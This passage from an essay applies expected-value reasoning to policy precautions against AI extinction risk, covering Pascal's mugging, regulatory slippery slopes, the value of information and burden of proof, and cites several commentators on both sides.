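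One way to do this is to average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Someone who is 90% sure that the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is right, and gives the remaining 10% to the figure of 12%, gets an average of about 1.5%, which is enough to justify the moderate precaution but not the drastic one. More than three-quarters of that average comes from the 10% chance that the pessimists are right, so even someone who mostly agrees with the optimists can have good reason to act.

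People who believe in Knightian uncertainty would reject the average, because they don't think anyone can assign those weights. They could instead compare how bad each mistake would be. Taking the moderate precaution unnecessarily wastes at most 0.75, while refusing it could forgo a gain of 11, so it seems better to take it. But this rule still requires some judgment about which probabilities are credible, because the result depends on the ends of the range. If the risk is between zero and 1%, taking the precaution can waste up to 1 and refusing it forgoes nothing, so by the same rule it seems better to refuse.

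Cowen's best argument also fits the formula, since it concerns *r* and C. If rivals would carry on regardless, one country's precaution might remove only 0.1% of the risk. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is then 100%, so the precaution isn't worth taking however dangerous AI is. If the precaution also helped a less careful rival win, *r* could be negative. This argument doesn't require the risk to be unpredictable, but a critic who makes it has to show that cooperation would fail.

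### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The formula can also lead to absurd results. The threshold falls as L rises, so a large enough loss seems to justify almost any precaution. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You are almost certain that he is lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem justified.

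Most people agree that you should keep the $5, but philosophers disagree about why:

- Perhaps the probability should fall as the threat grows, since anyone can name a bigger number at no cost.
- Perhaps a different stranger is just as likely to kill a trillion people if you *do* pay, so the two possibilities cancel out.
- Perhaps there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for the purpose of making decisions.
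- Perhaps people should ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in a million.

The last rule is simple, but it has to apply to all of a person's risks together, because someone who ignored a million independent one-in-a-million risks would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one of them.

If the risk from AI is around 1%, it is too large for the warning to be a Pascal's mugging. People insure their houses against fire at much lower odds, and they would not board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. There are also specific reasons to expect trouble from AI, but no comparable reasons to think that refusing to build a superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

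However, some arguments about AI do come close to it. One is to grant that the risk is negligible and then multiply it by the 10⁴⁵ future lives that might fill the galaxy. Another starts with a substantial risk but relies on a minute value of *r*. For example, someone might ask for a donation that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, and justify it by the number of people who might ever live. Critics have good reason to object to these arguments. An argument for a precaution is much more secure if it still succeeds when we count only people alive today.

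### Slopes that begin with regulation

Precautions can have bad consequences too, and some critics fear a slippery slope that starts with AI regulation. According to the podcast description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen finds people worried about AI too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of an uncertain risk. When Yudkowsky proposed enforcing a ban with airstrikes on "rogue data centers" if necessary, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution whether this would include data centers in Beijing or Tel Aviv, and whether bombing them would make anyone safer.

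In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes a coming conflict between officials who can't accept everyone having powerful AI and people who find the likely restrictions almost as appalling. He reports that American officials are already considering limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

If someone warned that regulating AI would lead to pervasive surveillance, we would ask for the steps, as Walton advises. Governments might begin by monitoring a few large data centers. As chips and training methods improved, smaller and smaller computers could produce a dangerous model, so governments would have to lower the size at which monitoring starts. Eventually, inspectors would need to know what people were running at home. There is no obvious size of computer at which monitoring would become oppressive. Volokh's point about costs also applies, because a government that has paid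 for a monitoring system can cheaply use it for other purposes.

This is a respectable slippery-slope argument, and it arguably has fewer doubtful steps than the AI-risk argument. It should be tested the same way, by how much the first step *adds* to the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose monitoring data centers would raise the chance of pervasive surveillance from 5% to 8%, and that surveillance would be a loss of 100 on the scale used above. The expected loss from the moderate precaution would then rise by 3, from 1 to 4, and its threshold would rise from 1% to 4%.

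But even without monitoring, pervasive surveillance may be more likely than it looks. If governments did nothing and an AI system helped someone start a deadly epidemic, frightened voters might accept much harsher controls than anyone is proposing now. Early, limited rules could therefore make pervasive surveillance less likely. A clear legal limit would also help, such as a law that exempts computers below a certain size and needs a large majority to change.

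Delay also has drawbacks. Suppose that advanced AI would save ten million lives a year through better medicine, and that a precaution delays it by one year. Ten million is 0.125% of the roughly eight billion people alive. If we count only their lives, the delay must lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points to save more lives than it loses on average. The ten million is also a forecast of what researchers will discover, so critics who call discoveries unpredictable can't rely on it.

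*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) lists further disadvantages of extraordinary measures. Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with the essay, quotes three: such measures tend to restrict people because of harms that nobody has yet suffered, they limit the freedom of people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of government. The second and third are good reasons to prefer ordinary laws that apply mainly to the companies building the most powerful systems. But waiting until someone has been harmed can't be a general rule for extinction, since nobody would be left to act on it afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

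### Cheap steps and better information

Under uncertainty, it is easier to justify steps that impose little burden and can be reversed. Supporters of a reversible step need less confidence at the start because they can correct a mistake once somebody notices it. The two camps agree on several such steps. The AI Futures Project notes that, like Narayanan and Kapoor, it favors transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, AI incident reporting and international cooperation.

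Information can be valuable even when it prevents nothing by itself. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 2%, and the moderate precaution costs 1 and saves 100 × *p*. If we have to decide now, the average risk is 1.1%, so taking the precaution gains 0.1 on average. If we could first learn from a study which figure was right, we would take the precaution only when the risk was 2%. We would then gain 1 in half of the cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.5. The study is therefore worth up to 0.4, or 40% of the precaution's cost.

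In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and a little more observation ended the worry. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research into AI could reduce uncertainty in a similar way, though probably less conclusively, because AI, unlike an asteroid, changes while people study it.

The calculation assumes that the precaution will still be available when the study is finished. Cowen's advice to learn more about safety by letting AI progress has the same weakness. Developers learn from each new system, but if there is a gray zone, people can't know how many more systems they can build before it is too late to use what they have learned.

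Some preparations also take a long time. LawAI, a research institute, argues that governments will need years to develop the ability to oversee very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has its own risks. A government can hire experts and write emergency plans without committing to use them. But an agency may be harder to close than to open, so its founders should give it narrow powers that expire on a set date.

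### Who bears the burden of proof

When neither side can prove its case, each tends to place the burden of proof on the other. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* describes both positions. Skeptics say that people have made every earlier technology safe by testing and improving it, so anyone who expects AI to be different must prove it. Worriers say that building something more powerful than all of humanity, with goals that may differ from ours, is obviously dangerous, so those who want to build it must prove it is safe.

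Neither side will get the proof it asks for, because nobody can prove that a superintelligence would be safe, or that it would be deadly, before one exists. It is more useful to ask how much evidence each action requires. Courts already do this. A judge may order a man to stay away from his neighbor on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to send him to prison, because a mistaken order harms him far less than a mistaken prison sentence.

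By this standard, someone who wants AI companies to report accidents needs only modest evidence of danger, while someone who wants to shut the industry down or bomb a data center needs a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments owe people reasons before restricting their freedom. But the AI Futures Project fairly asks whether the two apply this principle to rules they like, such as those against biased algorithms, which are also controversial.

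AI companies should also have to give reasons for thinking their systems are safe. They create the risk, they know more about their systems than anyone else, and most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe never agreed to the risk. For similar reasons, most countries require a drug company to test a new medicine before selling it, rather than making patients prove it is harmful. The company can't avoid the tests by arguing that the side effects are unpredictable. This rule also does harm, because some people die while a good medicine awaits approval.
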